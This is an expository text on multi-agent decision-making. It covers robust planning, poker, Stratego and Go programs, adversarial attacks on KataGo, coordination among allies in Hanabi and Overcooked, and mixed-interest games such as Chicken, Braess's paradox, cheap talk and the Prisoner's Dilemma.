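V(s) = max over a of min over T in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′) · V(s′) ].

Formally, nature becomes the opponent in a zero-sum stochastic game, which is why Garrido-Merchán pairs game theory's maximin value with robust control.

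The two-state example from the previous section shows how much an agent can lose by planning for the worst case. Staying in state A was worth 10 and moving to B was worth 18. Now suppose the move can fail and leave the agent in a third state with no reward forever, and the designer knows only that the chance of failure is between 0 and 50%. In the worst case, moving is worth 9, so the robust agent stays and gets 10. If the true chance of failure is 5%, moving is worth 17.1, so the agent loses 7.1 by staying, whereas it would gain only 1 by staying if the chance were 50%.

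Caution also compounds over many steps, because the usual method assumes the worst case separately in every state. The problem is generally intractable otherwise. On a route with ten steps, each with a failure chance of between 0 and 10%, the agent plans for a 65% chance of failing somewhere. If the true chance is 2% per step, the actual chance of failing somewhere is 18%. An enemy might well arrange ten bad steps in a row, but an agent that is merely unsure about the route has little reason to expect them.

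A middle course is to estimate what the opponent will do. In *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026), the agent counts the opponent's past actions in each state and plans against the resulting probabilities. In tests on a small coin-collecting grid game, this planner clearly outperformed versions of Q-learning, including one that also modelled the opponent. But the method assumes that the opponent's behaviour becomes stable. As the counts grow, each new observation changes the estimates less, so the agent can be slow to adapt if the opponent changes its habits late.

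### Poker, Stratego and other hidden-information games

Two-player poker fits the theory well, since one player wins what the other loses, but the game is enormous. Yang and Wang (2020) report in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 6 × 10¹⁶¹ distinguishable situations. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, makes such games manageable by keeping a separate regret for each action in each situation that a player can distinguish. Low regret in every situation implies low regret in the whole game. In the basic version, the program plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −3 for folding, it calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds.

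Two programs built on this idea, DeepStack and Libratus, beat professional poker players. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in 2018 that Libratus had played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists and won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Their later program Pluribus also beat professionals in six-player games, where the minimax theorem's guarantee does not hold.

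More recent work tries to win more from weak players. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a program that models its opponent and departs from equilibrium play to exploit it. Against 12 test opponents, the program gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand, and 0.821 against the most reckless one, although only six of the gains were statistically significant. Against near-equilibrium play, it lost 0.050 per hand. The paper treats this loss as a sign that the program remains roughly safe, but an opponent trained to exploit the program could win more, because an equilibrium player doesn't search for mistakes.

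In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and has to work out the other's arrangement during play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at about 10⁵³⁵. DeepNash, a 2022 program designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium through self-play, reached third place among ranked players on the Gravon platform and won nearly every match against earlier programs. Its successors are much cheaper to train. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. It combines self-play with a second network that predicts the hidden pieces and a search that refines each move.

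*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in only seven days on four graphics processors to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it led all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version. This resembles the advice to keep the average strategy, but the theorem covers only averaging strategies, which is different from averaging a network's parameters.

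Match results like these measure how well a program plays against the opponents it faced. They don't set an upper limit on its exploitability, because even the strongest human may never find its worst weakness.

### What trained attackers did to Go programs

Go has no hidden information, so perfect play wouldn't require randomising. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and chooses its moves by searching ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attempt to find KataGo's weak spots by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could look up how KataGo's network would reply to any position.

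The attacker learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise in time. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, a setting at which KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. KataGo still lost 97% of games when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and the attack could succeed even when it searched 10 million. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand. The attacker otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

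KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which attacker and defender took turns to train. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

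| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

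With these defences, KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, and the separately trained attacker in the arms race succeeded only when the defender searched little. But each defence worked better against old attacks than new ones, much as a rule that handles an oblivious adversary can fail against an adaptive one. The new attacks often took little computation. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. Most attacks were variations on the ring, and a human would find them no harder to answer, while the attack in the table's first row led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

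These losses are consistent with the theory of self-play, in which play approaches minimax if the learner has low regret over all its possible strategies. A neural network trained on a tiny fraction of possible positions isn't guaranteed to have that. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training process is at fault, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. They suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, or using DeepNash's approach to equilibrium, might remove the weakness, but they didn't test either. Their attackers could also practise against an opponent that never changed, which many real enemies can't do.

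KataGo has continued to improve since then. Its developers added a very strong new network in April 2026, but they caution that the ratings may be somewhat inflated because the networks play only each other. A weakness that all the networks share wouldn't show up in these ratings. The attack results cover only networks from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how the newest ones would fare.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary. Shin had studied the program for months and won the deciding game with calm territorial play. He said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Learning through self-play does little to reward such risks, because a trap that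 a human might fall into rarely works on an equally strong copy of the program.

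## Why is an ally not just a helpful part of the environment?

An ally wants exactly what the agent wants, so it is tempting to treat the ally as a part of the environment that happens to be helpful. This works if one planner chooses for everyone. Suppose several robots share a warehouse and a single reward. A planner who sees the whole state and controls every robot can treat their combined choice (a₁, …, aₙ) as one large action, and the Bellman equation keeps its form:

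V(s) = max over (a₁, …, aₙ) of [ R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) · V(s′) ].

The common-payoff game is then an MDP over joint actions, and the planner can rely on everything a lone agent can. The main difficulty is the number of joint actions. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the example of seven agents with six actions each. If each agent values only its own actions, they need 42 values per state in total, while the planner has to compare 6⁷ = 279,936 joint actions.

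If the robots choose for themselves, the equation is less useful. Garrido-Merchán points out that it preserves the value of the best joint action, but if several joint actions are equally good, it doesn't determine which one each agent will try to carry out its part of.

### Two equally good plans

Suppose two friends lose each other in a railway station and cannot call. Each must wait at the north or the south exit. Both get 10 if they choose the same exit and 0 if they don't.

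A planner could send both friends to the same exit, and either exit would do. Friends who choose separately have no way to break the tie. If each flips a coin, they meet half the time, for an expected payoff of 5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two coin flips are a Nash equilibrium. If the station had only one exit, they would always meet and get 10. An extra option never hurts a lone agent in an MDP, but here the second exit halves the friends' expected payoff.

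The best joint policy in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing its own part, all the agents would gain, and the policy would not have been the best. But other equilibria may be far from the best.

Practice can break the tie. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) gave the same payoffs to pairs of simple Q-learners. While both learners explore at random, each action earns 5 on average. Once chance makes one action look slightly better, a learner chooses it more often, which makes the matching action better for its partner. The pairs coordinated quickly, and about half settled on each solution.

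But the convention works only within the pair that learned it. Two agents from different pairs will fail to match about half the time, even though each scored 10 with its own partner, so we can't detect this problem from the training scores.

### The climbing game

Agents that learn separately can miss the best joint action even when there is only one. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game, in which both players receive the number in the chosen cell. The averages are what each action earns against a partner who picks at random:

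| | a | b | c | Row player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **Column player's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both play action a. But suppose the row player treats her partner as part of the environment and learns only what each of her own actions earns. Early on, both players explore almost at random, so action a earns her (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3 on average. Action c looks best to both players, so they begin by playing c together and earn 5.

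From there, the row player discovers that b earns 6 against c and switches to it. The column player then discovers that b earns him 7, and he switches too. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and then stayed at 7. A player who tries a alone now gets −30. If the column player started mixing a and b, he would have to choose a more than 73% of the time before a became the row player's best action.

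In an MDP, Q-learning would have found the best policy. Here each learner finds a best response to the other, but the pair ends up 4 points below the best outcome even though they have no conflict of interest. Claus and Boutilier argued that such learners will reach an equilibrium if their exploration fades in the right way, but not necessarily the best one.

Watching the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that estimated the payoff of every pair of actions and counted how often the partner had played each action. Such a learner can know about the payoff of 11, but it still rates each of its own actions by the average payoff against the partner's past behaviour, so it has much the same reason to avoid a.

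The size of the penalty for a mismatch matters too. In another of their games, two joint actions pay 10, a safe one pays 2, and mixing up the two good ones pays a penalty k:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a and c each earn (10 + k) / 3 on average, while b earns 0.67, so b, the safe action, looks best whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, a and c average −30, and Claus and Boutilier's learners almost always settled for the safe payoff of 2. With more agents, exploration disrupts coordination more often. If seven agents each explore 10% of the time, at least one is exploring in 52% of rounds.

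One remedy is optimism, which means rating each action by the best payoff it has ever produced. In the climbing game, the row player would rate her actions at 11, 7 and 5, her partner would rate his at 11, 7 and 6, and both would choose a. But in the penalty game, a and c both get a rating of 10, so the players may choose differently, as with the two station exits. Optimism also overrates actions that sometimes pay well by luck. Matignon and colleagues describe a version of the climbing game in which playing b together pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner would rate b at 14 and prefer it to a.

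Claus and Boutilier got better results by weighting the optimistic rating by the chance that the partner would play the matching action. In preliminary tests on the penalty game, this method reached one of the two best outcomes every time. The method requires learners to see each other's actions, and the pair still has to play together long enough to develop a shared habit.

### When each ally sees something different

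So far, both players have known the same facts about the world. Allies often know different facts, and the standard model for this case is the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. It is a stochastic game with one shared reward, except that the agents may not see the state. Each agent i receives its own observation oᵢ after every round. The probabilities of these observations, O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′), depend on the joint action and the new state s′.

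Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to an action. The aim is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward.

In Garrido-Merchán's single-decision example, a victim is trapped behind one of two equally likely doors. Two rescuers each get a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and then each enters one door. They score 10 if both choose the victim's door, −10 if both choose the empty one, and a penalty if they choose different doors.

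Someone who saw both signals could always send the rescuers in together and average 6. Without communication, each rescuer can follow their own signal. Both signals are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. If splitting up scores −2, following the signals averages 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36. If it scores −20, the average is −0.4, and the rescuers do better by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but when splitting up is penalized this heavily, they are useless unless the rescuers can share them.

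Finding the best policies is also much harder than in an MDP, which a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size). Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is limited and smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and theorists have proved that they have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is still only a conjecture for NP-complete problems. The best algorithms for Dec-POMDPs of this kind probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

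The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two allies. The environment gives each agent one square of a large grid, and each agent names a type of tile for its square. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of losing no points only if both follow the same legal tiling of the whole grid. In a grid 1,024 squares wide, ten bits per coordinate are enough to describe a square, but the agents' shared plan has to cover more than a million squares.

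In a longer version of the paper, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that two agents are enough for this hardness, even when their observations together reveal the state exactly. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for some easier problems in which the agents pursue a goal and don't affect each other's movements or observations. Letting agents communicate can improve their results, but it did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems studied in that paper.

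A Dec-POMDP can be turned into a single-agent problem with the same optimal value. The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. Because the right actions also depend on private information, the coordinator chooses a rule for each agent that gives an action for any private information the agent might have, such as "enter the door your signal points to".

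The difficulty now lies in the number of rules. Each rescuer has two possible signals and two doors, so there are 4 rules per rescuer and 16 pairs of rules. If three agents each have eight possible observations and four actions, each agent has 4⁸ = 65,536 rules, and the coordinator faces about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step. In problems with several steps, the coordinator must also track a joint probability distribution over the state and everything the agents have privately seen. To compute it, the coordinator needs the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't know.

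The coordinator also settles which of several equally good plans everyone follows. Agents that different people built and trained separately have no such coordinator.

### Meeting a new partner

Self-play, which worked well in poker and Go, trains an agent with a partner that shares all its habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why this training is safer against an enemy than with an ally. In the zero-sum game, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, it chooses a branch that would earn 8 if both played well, but if the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

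Researchers study two versions of the problem. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates and learns about them as they play, like a robot joining an existing football team. In zero-shot coordination, the agents have no time to learn about each other. Their designers can't agree on strategies in advance either, but each designer knows that the others are preparing for the same problem.

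*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the second version with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 in training. But if two agents trained separately each settle on one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out, so they earn 0.9 if both choose it.

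Their method, Other-Play, finds this lever by changing what the agent maximises. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the game unchanged. If J is the expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, the method maximises

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Relabelling can turn any of the nine levers into any other, so a preference for one of them gives no advantage. The tenth lever stays the same under every relabelling.

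### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or rank, and together they try to play five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if the players share a convention, which makes the game a good test of coordination.

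Renaming the colours doesn't change the game, so Hanabi has 5! = 120 colour symmetries. Hu and colleagues used them to add Other-Play to SAD, at the time the leading learning method for the game. They also tested a version of SAD with the extra training task of predicting whether a card is playable. They trained 12 networks with each method, varying the random starting point and the network's design, and then measured cross-play, the score when separately trained agents play together:

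| Training method | With its training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost the same, but the cross-play scores, with partners the agents did not train with, differ by nearly 20 points. One SAD agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play rules out conventions that depend on a particular colour, but it still allows arbitrary ones that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Card prediction helped even more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it pushed agents to rely on what they knew about the cards.

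The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher with 15 of the 20 players and lower with 3. But even with the Other-Play agent, 45% of games ended in three wrong plays, compared with 85% for the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues let players keep their points in such games, while *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) scores such games as 0, which would lower both averages.

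The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Playing well with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues had found that k-level reasoning, in which each level of agent learns to respond to the level below, produced poor cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) made it competitive, without using the symmetries, by training all the levels at the same time.

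### Overcooked with people

In the video game Overcooked, players share a kitchen and have to divide the work while staying out of each other's way. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. They trained some agents by self-play, others within a population of agents, and a third group with a network that imitated recorded human games. They then tested all of them in five kitchens with a second imitation network, trained on different human games.

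Agents from the first two groups did very well when paired with their own kind, but with the simulated human they often did no better than an agent that just copied people. Agents trained with a human model did much better. The model had to be good enough, however, because a planning program that used an inaccurate model got stuck in loops.

In a further test with 60 people, each person played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agents trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about equalled the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people partly narrowed the gap by adapting to the agent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents would usually go round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people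 gave way.

The human model may also have helped by exposing agents to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training in a population should have had the same benefit, but they didn't rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) provides some evidence that variety helps. It describes CoMeDi, a method that prepares an agent for many conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

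*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play by learning symmetries that go beyond renaming colours. Applying these symmetries to trained policies in Hanabi lowered the average score only from 23.59 to 23.34, which suggests that the symmetries turn one good way of playing into another. *CooT* (2025) is closer to ad hoc teamwork because its agent adapts to its partner based on how play unfolds. In its human study, participants played Overcooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

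These Hanabi and Overcooked results come from agents trained for a particular game, so we can't infer from them how well language-model agents would coordinate with new partners. Language-model agents might have an advantage because they learn from human writing. People who must meet in a city without arranging a place often choose a famous landmark, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Other-Play deliberately ignores labels of this kind. Two language models might both recognise the landmark but still interpret a Hanabi hint differently. A shared payoff removes any reason to exploit a partner, but partners still have to choose the same solution.

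## What is new when the other agent is neither ally nor enemy?

An agent that is neither ally nor enemy has payoffs of its own, and nobody can work them out from the first agent's payoffs. The Up and Down game in the first section gave only the row player's payoffs. Here is the complete game, with the column player's payoff after the comma:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
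| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Her payoffs are the same as before, so Down still gives her 1 more than Up in either column. The column player can see this, so he expects Down and picks Left, which gives him 1 instead of the 0 he would get from Right. Down-Left is the only equilibrium, with 2 for her and 1 for him. Both would prefer Up-Right, with 3 for her and 2 for him, but it isn't stable because she can get 4 by switching to Down, which leaves him with 0.

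Unlike the coin, the enemy and the ally, this column player has a preferred choice that depends on hers. He wants Right if she plays Up and Left if she plays Down. If he were sure she would play Up, she would get 3 instead of 2. She can't make him sure when both choose at the same time and only once. The next section looks at how she could.

### Why mixed interest is not a midpoint

A scale from ally to enemy can't represent every agent with its own aims. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses a similar scale when it asks students to place a street market, a small company and a team of warehouse robots from most cooperative to most competitive. Suppose the column player receives k times the row player's payoff, so that k = 1 makes him an ally and k = −1 an enemy. He prefers Right in both rows if k is positive, prefers Left in both if k is negative, and doesn't care if k = 0. No k makes him prefer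 Right against Up and Left against Down, as an agent with its own aims might. Ortega and Legg's β has the same limitation.

The scale lacks a second payoff function. The row player's own payoffs determine what an ally or an enemy wants, and describing nature takes only one more number, the chance of Right. Describing a column player with his own aims takes four, one for each cell, and a learner who sees only her own rewards can't observe them directly. Changing one of these numbers can change the outcome. If his payoff for Down-Left were −1 instead of 1, he would prefer Right in both rows, and she would get 4 instead of 2, although her payoffs hadn't changed.

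### Which guarantees survive

Some guarantees from the previous sections hold against nature or an enemy but not always with an ally. The next table compares these three cases with the mixed case. In the table, "no" means that the property fails in at least some games. When the other side is nature, an equilibrium is an optimal policy.

| | Nature | Enemy | Ally | Mixed interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
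| Does the problem have one value? | Yes | Yes | Yes, that of the best joint plan | No |
| Are equilibria interchangeable? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can an equilibrium pay more than the security level? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are extra options harmless? | Yes | Yes | Only with a joint plan | No |
| Is information harmless? | Yes | Yes | Only with a joint plan | No |
| Is communication useful? | Nobody to talk to | No | Yes | Up to a point |

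*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) notes that problems with an ally and problems with an enemy both have a well-defined value, even when several policies achieve it. With an ally, however, that value is only what the best joint plan would earn, and the two friends at the station could still miss each other.

The game of Chicken shows how the first two properties fail. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs:

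| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and gets 7 while the second swerves and gets 2. In another the roles are reversed. In a third, each driver swerves two-thirds of the time, and they crash one time in nine. Swerving earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 on average and going straight earns 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so neither driver can do better by changing the mix. The game is therefore worth 2, 4.67 or 7 to the first driver, depending on the equilibrium.

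These equilibria are not interchangeable either. If each driver follows the one she prefers, both go straight and get 0. A driver can guarantee herself 2, her security level, by swerving, but two of the three equilibria give the first driver more. Similarly, the column player in the Up and Down game can guarantee himself only 0.67, by playing Right a third of the time, but gets 1 in equilibrium. An agent that treats everyone as an enemy and settles for its security level can therefore give up something the other side would gladly have let it have.

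The lack of a single value also affects planning over time, because the Bellman equation needs one number for the worth of each future state. With γ = 0.9, moving to a state in which the drivers play Chicken is worth 1.8, 4.2 or 6.3 to the first driver. She could not decide from the payoffs alone whether to take a safe 3 instead. Garrido-Merchán explains that replacing the maximum in the equation with a game's solution works for zero-sum games, and for common-payoff games if the agents coordinate, but not in general.

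### When extra options hurt

Suppose the row player in the Up and Down game couldn't play Down, and the column player knew it. He would pick Right, and she would get 3 instead of the 2 she gets when Down is available. Having the extra action leaves her worse off, even though it is better than Up in both columns, because he changes his choice when he knows she has it. She can't avoid this loss by deciding not to use Down, since he would have no reason to believe her.

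The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a similar effect in road traffic in 1968. Suppose drivers can take a northern or a southern route from a suburb to a city. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes an hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it. Half the drivers take each route, so everybody needs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 hours.

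The city then builds a link between the two routes that takes no time to cross. Drivers can now start on the northern narrow road, cross over, and finish on the southern narrow road. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver loses by choosing it over a wide one. In the new equilibrium, everybody uses both narrow roads and spends 2 hours driving. A driver who goes back to the old northern route would still take 1 + 1 = 2 hours, so nobody gains by switching alone.

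The free link has raised the travel time to 4/3 of what it was. A planner who directed every car could leave the link empty and keep the time at 1.5 hours. Economists call the ratio of the travel time in equilibrium to the travel time under such a planner the price of anarchy, and Garrido-Merchán describes it as the loss from decentralisation. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio cannot exceed 4/3 when delays grow linearly with traffic, as they do on these roads.

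### When information hurts

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, describe a game with a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, and then the second names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

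If neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour, because this earns him $3 on average while copying earns $2. Both players then average $3. If both have seen the card, both name its true colour and get $2. It is enough to show the card to the first player, as long as the second player knows about it. She names the true colour, he copies her, and each gets $2. The remaining cases follow in the same way:

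| Who has seen the card | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| First player, openly | $2 | $2 |
| Second player, openly | $1 | $4 |
| First player, secretly | $6 | $0 |

The first player would therefore pay up to $1 to prove that she hasn't looked at the card, and the second player would pay up to $1 to stop her from looking. An outsider who knows the card could profit by offering to keep quiet. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study more generally which outcomes an informed outsider can bring about by choosing what to tell the players.

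The table's last row suggests that information itself may not be the problem. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that the usual examples compare equilibria of two different games. He argued for placing both cases inside one larger game, and showed that a player who gets better information in that game can't be worse off if no one else's information changes.

The card game illustrates his point. Suppose the second player doesn't know whether the first has looked. If he thinks the chance that she has looked is below one in three, he still names the other colour, and she gets $6 if she has looked and an average of $3 if she hasn't. If he thinks the chance is above one in three, he copies her, and she gets $2 either way. As long as his belief stays the same, looking at the card never makes her worse off. She loses money only if he comes to believe the chance that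 she has looked is above one in three. But people often can't hide that they have learned something, so an agent may still have good reason to refuse information.

In zero-sum games, better information never hurts the player who receives it, and *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) notes that a player also benefits when her opponent's information gets worse. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, point out that information is sure to be harmless in these games only if the players start from common beliefs. They found that even a small departure from these conditions can give players a reason to refuse information, and that this can happen in coordination games too. Allies who follow the best joint plan can always ignore news, but without such a plan they may react to it by settling on a worse equilibrium.

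*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003), the source of the card game, identified a class of games in which information helps everyone. In these games, one combination of payoffs is best for every player. The card game isn't one of them, because each player would most like to be the only one who guesses right.

Seeing another player's move can also hurt the player who sees it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) cites games in which moving first is an advantage. In Chicken, if the second driver can see the first driver's choice before choosing, the first driver goes straight. The second then swerves and gets a payoff of 2, compared with the 4.67 she would average in the mixed equilibrium.

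### How much can they usefully tell each other?

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. A friend at the station who says "I'll be at the north exit" solves the problem, because once the other believes her, she has no reason to go anywhere else. An enemy's message is useless, because he would be worse off believing whatever she wants him to believe. Promising to play Up doesn't help the row player in the Up and Down game. She gets 2 more from Right than from Left in both rows, so she would make the same promise to encourage Right even if she meant to play Down.

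When interests partly agree, messages can carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. Suppose the head of a department knows how much money it needs, with every amount from £0 to £100,000 equally likely. The finance director wants to grant exactly what it needs, while she wants him to grant £5,000 more than that. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount that person prefers.

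She can't simply tell him the figure. If he believed her, she would add £5,000. If he then subtracted £5,000, she would add £10,000, and so on. But a vague message can be credible:

| Message | Actual need | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £0 to £13,333 | £6,667 |
| Middle | £13,333 to £46,667 | £30,000 |
| High | £46,667 to £100,000 | £73,333 |

He grants the midpoint of the range, which is his best guess. If she needs £13,333, she would like £18,333, halfway between the first two grants, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. If she needs less, she prefers "low", because "middle" would bring her too much. The ranges get wider towards the top, which makes the next grant up large enough to discourage exaggeration.

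On a scale from 0 to 1, with a bias of b between the two preferred amounts, an equilibrium with N ranges exists only if

2N(N − 1) · b < 1.

Here b is 0.05. Three ranges give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four give 1.2, which is above it. If she wanted £25,000 extra, b would be 0.25, and even two ranges would be too many, because they give exactly 1. He could then learn nothing from her messages and would grant £50,000 whatever she said. He may also ignore her when b is small, because for any bias there is an equilibrium in which her messages carry no information.

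Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, equilibria divide the possible facts into ranges like this. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof that confirmed the theorem.

With three messages, the director's typical (root-mean-square) error falls from about £28,900 to £12,600. He can't trust her to name the exact figure because she is tempted to exaggerate, and this leaves both of them worse off. If he could trust her, his error would be zero, and every grant would be only £5,000 below what she wants, compared with a typical gap of £13,600 under three messages.

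### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Up and Down game, only the row player has a dominant action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players have one. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

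Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Both value every dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and doesn't care about the other's streets. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each gets 2 × 20,000 = 40,000. But if one cleans its streets while the other fights global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Neither fund wishes the other harm, and they share a cause.

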